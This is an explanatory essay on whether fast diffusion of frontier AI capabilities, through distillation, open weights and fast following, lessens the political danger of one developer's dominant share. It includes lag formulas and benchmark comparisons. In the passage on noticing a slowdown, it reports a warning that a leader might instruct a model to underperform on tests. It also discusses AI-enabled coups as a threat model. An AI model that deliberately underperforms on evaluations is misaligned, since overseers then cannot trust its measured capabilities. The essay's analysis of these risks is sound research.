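# Does rapid copying of frontier AI make concentrated capability less dangerous?

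## The argument that fast copying makes a high share less alarming

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence in existence at a given date. At present that mostly means large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then converse, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Building one at the frontier takes so much money and computing power that only a handful of companies try, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, with several Chinese companies some way behind. The public frontier includes only released models, while the internal frontier also includes unreleased ones and can be weeks or months ahead. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had a version from 24 February, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous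 analyst scaling01 (2026).

A frontier share is the fraction of frontier-level capability, or of frontier models, that one or a few developers hold at a point in time. There is no standard way to calculate it, and the result depends heavily on the method. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, and measures the fraction of a year's total that went into the largest model. That fraction was about 78% for ResNet-101 in 2018 and 46% for GPT-3 in 2020. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, looks at which developers lead on tests. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

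Frontier AI looks much less concentrated when measured by usage. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computes the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure used by competition authorities that sums the squares of firms' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Usage of frontier models scores about 1,150, roughly what nine equal firms would produce, while the advanced packaging of AI chips, further up the supply chain, scores 8,100. But a company could have the best model in the world and few customers, so low concentration in usage is only weak evidence that capability is spread out.

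People who worry about a high share tend to worry more about politics than prices. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse, but advanced AI could do much of their work. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same powerful systems, a small group would still find it hard to take over because different actors could keep each other in check, and that the danger comes when a few have far stronger systems than the rest. With only one leading project, no outsider would have the expertise to audit its models, and the government and army would depend on one supplier. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds that the leader could also gain power more slowly, by growing rich enough to bypass existing institutions or by distorting what everyone else knows.

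A high share on one date, however, does not show how long its holder will keep it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes this point about AI markets in a 2026 policy brief, which treats concentration "in a static sense" as less important than whether rivals can still contest the market over time. The political version of the argument is that if other developers reproduce each new capability within months, nobody has exclusive use of it for long, so even a very high share is weak evidence of political danger. On this view, fast copying is a counter-indicator, a measurement that should lower concern when another measurement looks alarming, and concentration would become dangerous only once copying slowed.

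### How capabilities spread

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others who can use it without that developer's permission. This excludes ordinary customers. Many people use ChatGPT, but OpenAI can cut off any of them, so it still controls the capability. Diffusion has three main channels.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student on the answers. If possible, it also uses the reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its answer, which providers now usually hide or summarise. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, describes the gain as turning part of an expensive discovery process into a cheaper learning problem. It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Anthropic has several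 times reported tracing distillation to Chinese companies, as scaling01 notes, while Sequoia Capital also credits those companies' researchers, computing power and engineering.

A developer that releases a model with open weights lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, usually without the training data or code. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model. Because nobody can recall it afterwards, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this kind of spread irreversible. It depends entirely on somebody deciding to publish the weights, and it favours those with a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer.

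The remaining channel is fast following, in which a developer reaches a known capability by training its own model, helped by published or leaked methods and by knowing that the capability is possible. A follower can skip many of the leader's dead ends. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research institute RAND, starts from the observation that reproducing a capability tends to become cheaper once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Forethought estimated that development costs at the frontier were rising roughly 2.5-fold a year, while the computation needed for a fixed level of performance was falling roughly threefold a year. The paper concluded that less wealthy groups could often replicate a frontier capability one to two years later, which is much slower than "within months".

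It also matters who does the copying. Elite diffusion spreads a capability to a handful of other well-resourced companies and states, while broad diffusion spreads it to many independent organisations and people who can run, adapt and use it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants broad diffusion and proposes a research commons with enough resources to work at the frontier in the open. An argument that relies on rivals restraining each other might need only elite diffusion.

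### Lag and capability gap

There are at least three ways to measure how far followers are behind the frontier. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower on the same date, in points, task length or some other unit.

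An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Suppose two developers take the same test every four months.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 |
| 4 | 55 | 50 |
| 8 | 60 | 55 |
| 12 (today) | 80 | 60 |

The follower scores 60 today, which the leader scored at month 8, so the backward-looking lag is four months, as it was at months 4 and 8. But the capability gap has grown from 5 points to 20. If the follower keeps gaining 5 points every four months, it will need sixteen months to reach 80. The backward-looking lag does not capture this change.

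Real figures diverge in the same way, though less dramatically. scaling01 compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Looking backward, the analysis placed Kimi K3 about four to five months behind the American frontier. Looking forward, it projected that Chinese models would reach the estimated level of Mythos Preview about 8.6 to 11 months after that model's launch, depending on whose trend one extends. The projections extend straight lines through a few years of data, and the ECI scores of both models were estimates at the time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 was level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51 on the index it used.

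### Two worlds with the same share

Suppose one developer made eight of the ten models at the frontier, a share of 80%. Any measure of concentration taken today would be the same whether followers need 4 months or 36 to match today's best model.

The leader has the frontier to itself for a twelfth of a four-year presidential term in the four-month world and for three quarters of one in the 36-month world. The capability gap differs even more. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every four months. If leader and followers both keep to that trend, a four-month lag is one doubling and a 36-month lag is nine, a factor of 512. So when the followers' models can do a day's work, the leader's can do two days' work in the four-month world and about two working years' work in the 36-month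 world. It is hard to deny that the leader is politically more dangerous in the 36-month world.

Fast copying can still make misuse worse, because a capability that spreads to the leader's rivals in four months may reach criminals soon after. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, values the interval before a dangerous capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" for society. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* makes a related case for Project Glasswing, the scheme under which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos. A short lag leaves society and defenders less time to prepare. The argument about frontier share therefore concerns only the danger of a dominant developer, and it can be right about that even if misuse gets worse.

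### A leader who stays ahead

In the table above, the follower reaches every score the leader has posted, up to 60, exactly four months late, and never leads. So a leader can stay ahead permanently even when the lag is short. Pilz and colleagues explain why this may be the normal case. More efficient training lets more developers afford a given level of performance, but it also lets the biggest spender buy more performance. Each capability therefore spreads, while the biggest spender keeps discovering the next one first, unless performance runs into a ceiling.

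In the four-month world, the leader could therefore have nine successive periods of exclusive possession in three years, each with a different capability and with no gaps between them. The lag measures how long each period lasts, but not whether the same company holds them all. That depends on turnover, and the OECD's evidence on turnover is somewhat encouraging. The number of developers on what it calls the AI economic frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a place there typically lasts only a few months. But that frontier consists of the best models available at each price, so it can include a cheap model of middling ability. Rapid turnover there is compatible with little turnover among the most capable models.

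### The five premises

Spelled out, the reassuring argument needs the following:

1. Followers catch up with the frontier within months.
2. The copies are as good as they look.
3. The copies reach actors who can check the leader.
4. A lead of months is too short to seize or entrench power.
5. If diffusion slowed, people would notice in time to act.

If all five premises hold, a high share is little cause for alarm about the leader. But someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together only about a 33% chance. A weaker conclusion, that a high share is less alarming with fast copying than without it, needs much less support, and the two-worlds comparison nearly establishes it alone. People can defend this weaker conclusion and then rely on the stronger one without having supported it.

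Dated test scores are the most direct evidence of how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, and by 8 points on the ECI. This lag is measured from the leader's release of a model, so any months of private use before then add to the lead.

Copies may be less capable than their benchmark scores suggest, because a developer can train towards well-known benchmarks. Kimi K3's standing, for example, varied with the test. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model only a week older, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI chose to publish. On a popular index of everyday usefulness, scaling01 put it about a month and a half behind the American frontier. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it still trailed a seven-month-old model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven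 months for cyber capabilities, longer than the overall average. Public leaderboards are weaker evidence here than tests that followers cannot prepare for, government evaluations, and experiments that train a student model on a teacher model and measure what fails to carry over.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), developers outside the top 20 increased their share of open-model downloads from 20% to more than half. This suggests broad diffusion, but downloads don't measure use. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum, points out that running AI at scale still depends on a concentrated hardware industry. According to Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The effect of copying also depends on which checks the recipients can apply. A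 rival company can take away customers, but a court or legislature needs people able to examine the leader's systems, and a copy of an older model may or may not help them.

The claim that a lead of months is too short is the hardest to test, because the situation it describes has never arisen. Forethought cites an estimate by its researcher Tom Davidson of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone brings about three years' worth of progress at recent rates. If so, a four-month lead would matter as much as a thirty-six-month lead does today, and the two invented worlds would be equivalent. 80,000 Hours also considers that the acceleration may not happen, or may fizzle and let laggards catch up. This premise therefore depends largely on how fast automated research would go. Leaders could also become entrenched without a coup. Pilz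 and colleagues note that early leaders can gain network effects and economies of scale that outlast their advantage in performance. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, reports the concern that dominant firms can entrench themselves even through open releases, by setting the standards that others build on.

*Extreme power concentration* argues that automation shifts power from workers to the owners of capital even when many rivals have equally good systems. Fast copying among companies does nothing to prevent this shift, so the argument from fast copying can at best show that no single developer will dominate.

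A slowdown in copying would be hard to notice early, because the backward-looking lag can be recorded only after a follower has caught up. The 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 became a data point only when R1 appeared, and *How far behind are open models?* assigns each closed gap to the follower's release date. Secrecy could delay the news further. Forethought observed in 2025 that no rule required developers to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally, and warned that a leader might instruct a model to underperform on tests. In the two invented worlds, an observer who watches only the followers sees the same thing for the first four months. The difference shows in the fifth month, when no match appears in the slow world, and by then the leader there has 32 months of its lead left.

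## What theory predicts about how quickly followers catch up

In theory, a follower's lag depends mainly on how much less computing power it has than the leader and on how fast the price of a given capability falls. That price falls because chips do more calculation per dollar each year and because better training methods get more performance out of the same calculation. Pilz and colleagues combine these two trends into a measure they call compute efficiency, the performance gained per dollar spent on training. It can rise fast. Training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

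### Access and performance effects

In the model from "Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities", rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect makes it cheaper to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer, including the one with the largest budget, reach higher performance for the same money.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. Models gain some capability, X, above a performance threshold that nobody can reach at first. The large investor reaches it after one round of efficiency gains, the company after a second and the individual after a third. By then the large investor's models are far past the threshold. Until the company catches up, the large investor may have a monopoly on whatever X makes possible.

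The example also assumes that everyone has the same access to better methods and that the only way to get a capability is to train a model. In practice, the leader has a larger advantage in both budget and methods than the example gives it. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. OpenAI described the architecture and training data of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost nothing about either for GPT-4. However, followers can download weights that others release and can learn from the leader's models, which the example rules out.

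The leader also loses its advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more spending can't improve them much. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that when a score has an upper limit, expensive and cheap models both approach it, and the gap between them eventually shrinks whatever their budgets. But a follower can remain six months behind while the gap in points goes to zero, because the leader has stopped gaining points. So a narrowing gap on a test with a maximum score of 100% is weak evidence that followers are speeding up.

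### A formula for the lag

Pilz and colleagues put no number on the lag, but a rough one follows from similar assumptions. Suppose the leader first reaches a capability using an amount of training compute C, and at that moment the follower has only C/k. The follower's compute then grows g-fold a year, while the compute needed for that capability falls f-fold a year. After t years the follower has (C/k) × g^t and needs C/f^t. It catches up when these are equal, which happens when (f × g)^t = k. Taking natural logarithms gives:

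lag in years = ln k / (ln f + ln g)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has k = 10, so ln k is about 2.3. If its compute doesn't grow (g = 1) and the compute needed falls threefold a year (f = 3), the lag is 2.3 divided by 1.1, or about 25 months. If its compute also grows fivefold a year, the lag is about 10 months.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of k, even large differences in compute produce moderate lags. With f = 3 and g = 5, a rival with half the leader's compute is about 3 months behind, and one with a hundredth is about 20 months behind. People with tiny budgets would wait much longer, since their compute is unlikely to grow fivefold a year. Someone with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute and no growth would wait more than eight years. So if everyone had to train their own models, capability would spread quickly among well-funded developers but very slowly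 to the wider public.

The leader's growth affects the lag only through k. If leader and follower expand their compute at the same rate, k and the lag stay the same. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's fourfold, k rises by 25% annually. With f = 3, the lag then lengthens by about a month a year, which an observer could easily miss.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

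The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predict text. From these they estimated that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. A tenfold shortfall in compute is 3.3 halvings, so a follower whose compute never grew would be about 27 months behind, or 17 to 47 months across that interval. The estimate covers pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, but not the later training that makes it a useful assistant or teaches it to reason.

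Hardware improvements shorten the catch-up time a little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that calculation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. A follower with a constant budget therefore has g = 1.3, which cuts the 25 months to about 20. Faster growth requires more spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a fivefold rate is plausible for an ambitious follower but somewhat generous.

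A newer central estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), puts f at 6, with a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall a year. The paper placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks, the approach behind the ECI. It then compared models of different sizes that shared the same training recipe to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributed the rest of the frontier's rise to better methods. The comparison used only twelve models, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The two older generations implied falls of four- to fivefold and the newest about twentyfold, and the paper has no explanation for the difference.

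The same paper's other methods gave central figures from 2.7-fold to 20-fold. One of them looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Its median was about tenfold a year, with results from twofold to 400-fold. The authors considered this method unreliable. In one of their examples, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that would be an improvement of more than 200 million-fold.

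The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, nevertheless prefers the direct method for questions about followers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up, the rate at which the training compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be faster because it benefits from distillation and fast following. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set new records for low training compute. The median result was a 16-fold fall a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The paper's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

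These numbers have weaknesses. The method picks the model trained with the least compute at each score, so one entry that understates a model's compute can set the whole trend. Early versions gave about 200-fold until the author corrected a few entries. The method also ignores the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer. A commenter on the forum that carried the full analysis objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had made up for poor methods with enormous compute. Without those models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter still thought that training aimed at the benchmarks inflated the result, but their own forecast for the following year implied roughly a 13-fold fall, which is also well above threefold.

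The resulting lags for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute are as follows.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed (f) | Lag if follower's compute is constant | Lag if it grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
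| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

The lag is less uncertain than f, at least when leader and follower expand at the same pace. It then depends on how quickly the frontier moves in total, which is easier to observe than how much of that movement comes from better methods. On the 2025 paper's scale, ten times the compute is worth about 0.39 units of capability, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would therefore be about 8 months behind. The separate results for the three Llama generations differ on f by a factor of five, but they all give a lag of between 6 and 10 months.

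The analysis so far treats f as the same for everyone, which is probably too optimistic about followers. Gundlach and colleagues reran old and new training methods on small models and found that the most important improvement saved more compute at larger scale. Replacing LSTMs, an older design, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so applying this result to frontier systems is extrapolation. If the pattern holds, though, developers with less compute benefit less from the same discovery. The effect might be minor for a company with a tenth of the leader's compute, but it could be large for a university with a ten-thousandth.

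*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the rate at which methods improve as depending on the compute that developers spend on experiments. A follower that ran a tenth as many experiments as the leader and had to find every method itself would then have a lower f. The two have the same f in the formula only if methods leak or other developers publish them.

### Why actual lags are shorter

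Benchmark measurements put the best followers about three to seven months behind the leader. On most of the assumptions above, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should be further behind. With f = 3 and g = 5, the formula predicts a seven-month lag for a follower with about a fifth of the leader's compute and a three-month lag for one with about half. So if followers really have only a tenth, something is reducing the compute they need by a factor of two to five. With f = 6, the unexplained factor is smaller, about 1.4 to 4.

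Putting MIRI's 60-fold figure into the formula would remove most of the discrepancy but would not explain it. MIRI's measure of catch-up already includes the benefits of known methods and of training on a stronger model's outputs, as well as any gains from training towards the benchmarks. Using it therefore mostly restates the fact that followers have been quick.

Part of the saving could come from differences in skill. *Is there "Secret Sauce'' in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers have differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability, while improvements shared by the whole industry amounted to only 7.5-fold over the period it studied. A follower that uses compute efficiently can therefore quickly match a less efficient leader. Grok 3 was the first model in MIRI's data to reach one of the higher score brackets. About a week later,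 Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same bracket with, by MIRI's source, much less compute. The two developers used different recipes, and neither had copied the other.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the follower's speed as the sum of its own research and knowledge spreading from the leader, with the second term proportional to the capability gap. In the illustrative case, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, and needs twelve months to draw level if the leader stops completely. Copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. At the assumed rate, copying alone would halve the gap in about six and a half months and never quite close it. Gan took the six and twelve months from a published scenario, and the 81% follows from them, so none of these figures is evidence about actual companies. But the model's structure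 explains how a follower can stay close behind a moving leader and still struggle to pass it, which a formula with constant f cannot show.

### Three ways to make up for a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay, by Anson Ho, first author on both earlier estimates of f, considers whether such companies could make up the difference by out-innovating the leaders, replicating their innovations or learning from their models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it benefits the poorer company more than the richer one, since a tenfold gap is still tenfold if both become three times more efficient.

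Followers could catch up by out-innovating the leader. Scarcity can encourage efficiency, and DeepSeek has produced several notable methods for it. A company with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails. Ho still thinks the richer companies probably have the advantage. They use most of their compute for experiments, some discoveries are more useful at larger scale, and they can pay researchers more. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Modern language models built on the transformer, the laws relating model performance to scale, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

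Followers can replicate innovations quickly. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, a near-replica of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They built it knowing only the broad outline of the design, since the full paper on AlphaFold 2 came out on the same day as their own. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, although by Ho's rough calculation it used about half the compute.

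Reasoning models spread faster still. OpenAI announced o1, the first of them, in 2024, and several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek R1 used about a tenth as much compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Even with f = 60, the formula gives a lag of about 7 months for a follower with a tenth of the compute and no growth in compute, but DeepSeek took just over four months. Ho also repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within two weeks of the announcement.

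These two cases are better evidence of how fast an idea can spread than of how fast followers can keep up in general. Researchers and journalists remember the spectacular replications, and o1 depended on an unusually large and unusually cheap improvement. A developer that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months, while the leader kept working. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have a lot to work out for themselves. Leaders copy too. They read the academic literature, hire from smaller rivals and can study open models as easily as anyone else. Ho doubts that replication favours poorer companies strongly enough to offset a tenfold gap.

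**Learning from rivals' models.** Developers learn from rivals' models mostly through distillation, which Ho takes more seriously than the other two routes, although the evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, the fragments of text from which a model learns. Ho treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution, since it was only part of the training process. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models are another hint. They may have several times fewer parameters than the originals, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The small models were clearly worse on other tests, especially those requiring broad knowledge.

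From this Ho infers, with little confidence, a several-fold gain in efficiency across a broad range of abilities, and larger gains for narrow ones. He doesn't expect the gain to reach tenfold, because a much smaller student model cannot hold all of its teacher's knowledge, and reasoning in particular seems to require the follower to do its own large-scale training by trial and error. So the three routes together probably narrow a tenfold gap to something like two- to fivefold. This agrees well with the two- to fivefold saving that the formula left unexplained. Both numbers are rough, so the agreement is partly luck, but it does mean that ordinary efficiency gains and a several-fold boost from the leader's own work are about enough to explain the short lags.

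### Whether a follower could overtake the leader

A follower can get close to the frontier by replicating and learning from rivals' models, but it can only move ahead through its own innovation. Ho does not rule this out. A company that has caught up cheaply needs just one large discovery to get ahead, and reasoning models show that discoveries of that size still happen. The 61-fold spread in efficiency between developers also suggests that overtaking is possible, since a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would pull ahead if its methods were more than ten times as efficient. But the spread compares the best developers with the worst, and the leaders are unlikely to be among the worst. A new leader would also have trouble staying ahead, because richer rivals could adopt its discovery and run it at ten times the scale.

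Followers are more likely to overtake the leader by closing the compute gap. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* concludes that a developer is unlikely to keep its lead without access to rapidly expanding compute, so a leader that fell behind in data centres would probably lose its place within a few years. Ho doesn't expect Chinese developers to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, because of American export controls on advanced chips and the difficulty of producing them in China. After that, domestic production, smuggling or renting computers abroad could help them narrow it. The gap could also widen, because American companies are building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies cannot yet match, and leaders with more compute may be able to run more AI systems to speed up their own research. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and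 Chinese AI may already be growing.

A single change of leader could leave the frontier share as high as before. Only frequent turnover would weaken any one developer's hold on the frontier, and the theory gives little reason to expect such turnover while one developer has ten times the compute of another.

The leader also partly controls how much followers save by learning from its models. Ho points out that leading companies could keep their strongest models to themselves or restrict them to selected customers. With f between 3 and 6, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute that lost the whole two- to fivefold saving would again lag by about 8 to 10 months, even if its compute kept growing fivefold a year. If its compute also stopped growing, the lag would be between 15 and 25 months.

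## Public benchmark measurements of the lag

In most published measurements, followers trail the frontier by two to seven months. These measurements require only each model's score and release date, but researchers combine the data in different ways, and their choices can double or halve the result, even for the same model on the same day.

### From scores and dates to a lag

yaroslavvb used the simplest method. Take an open model with score S that came out on date D, and find T, the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more. The lag is D − T. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and the first closed model to reach its score was GPT-5.4, from 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months.

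The scores have to be comparable across years, which is difficult because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, as the best models approach the maximum score. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a statistical model meant to get around this by estimating the capability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. An AI model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, although it only scores models with results on at least four benchmarks. On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

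The measured lag also depends on which days are counted. yaroslavvb measures the lag on the day an open model comes out, while Epoch AI, in its more recent work, averages it over every day. The daily average is longer because the lag grows by a day each day until the next record-setting open model. If such models appear every three months, the average is about a month and a half longer than the lag at release.

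Deciding what counts as catching up is harder. In the table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an uncertainty interval from 148.4 to 159.3. A follower with exactly the leader's ability would score lower about half the time by chance, so there is a case for treating near misses as ties. But the lag then depends on how large a gap is allowed. The next table gives Kimi K2.6's lag on 30 April 2026, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and counted from the release of a closed model that it had not matched.

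| Largest shortfall that counts as a tie | Clock starts with | Lag on 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.4 months |
| 2 points | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 4.6 months |
| 3 points | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 2.8 months |

A tolerance of three points, well inside the uncertainty interval, roughly halves the lag.

### Open against closed models

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score that both groups had reached, it measured how much later the open models reached it, then averaged the delays. The average capability gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant,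 so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counted as matching GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

The gap varied a lot over the almost three years that the average covers. In the summer of 2024 there was no gap, because Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap reopened in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

The May 2026 estimate of a four-month lag and an 8-point capability gap (interval 7 to 11 points) covers only 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch AI took the best open model on each day and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. If Epoch AI had instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been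 six months.

The 8-point gap seems too large for a four-month lag, mostly because the two figures treat ties differently. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links faster growth at the frontier to the rise of reasoning models, and the frontier has since climbed by about 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, 8 points should take 6.4 to 6.9 months. The 8 points are a plain difference between two scores, while the four-month figure counts an open model as level with closed models that scored somewhat higher. Without that allowance the lag is six months, close to what the points imply. The October figures show the same pattern, with a reported lag of 3.5 months when 7 points at 15 a year would take 5.6.

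Six months is probably the better central estimate, because the 5% rule always resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor. A follower counts as having caught up more easily when its score is less certain. If Epoch AI ran more tests on the same models and narrowed the uncertainty, the measured lag would grow.

Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), describes the change from October to May as a slight widening. This is weak evidence of a trend, because four months lies well within the October interval and the two estimates used different methods. Points are also not quite comparable between the two estimates. In October, Epoch AI compared its 7-point gap to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, but by the May edition, after new benchmark results, those two models were less than 3 points apart. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a further change to the statistical method in November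 2026, so comparisons between older and newer scores need care.

### Chinese against American models

Epoch AI also compared countries, using data up to December 2025. Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 had come from the United States, and Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For each day, Epoch AI measured the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month gap followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which no Chinese model matched until May 2024.

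Epoch AI expected China's lag behind the US to resemble the lag of open models behind closed ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the American leaders are closed. Instead, the Chinese lag is about twice the 3.5 months that Epoch AI had found for open models over nearly the same period. Part of the reason is that some of the best open models in 2024 were American. The method also contributes, because the comparison between countries averages over days and uses a strict one-point tolerance.

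The size of that tolerance can change the measured lag by months. In mid-December 2025 the best Chinese model in the data was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points, 1.5 fewer than OpenAI's o3 at 146.8. The lag was therefore eight months, counted from o3's release in April. With a tolerance of two points, Qwen3-Max would have matched o3, and the lag would have been just over five months, counted from Grok 4's release in July.

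### Task length

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox web browser, reached a similar figure using scores from METR, a research nonprofit, for the length of task that models complete half the time. Mozilla's September 2026 report fitted trend lines to these scores and found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The closed models could handle tasks that take a human expert 8 to 12 hours.

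Mozilla also calculated that the task length of open models was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. The 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' pace. At these rates, open models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month and overtake closed models after about 11 months, which is a reason to distrust the rates. If closed models double every four months, as scaling01 found, the two rates are practically the same and the lag stays about the same.

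Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The choice of measure affects the impression the report gives. In the first edition, from July 2026, Mozilla put the performance gap at "just 3%". This is a gap in capability, and at the speed the frontier is advancing, a few per cent on a benchmark index could amount to a lag of several months.

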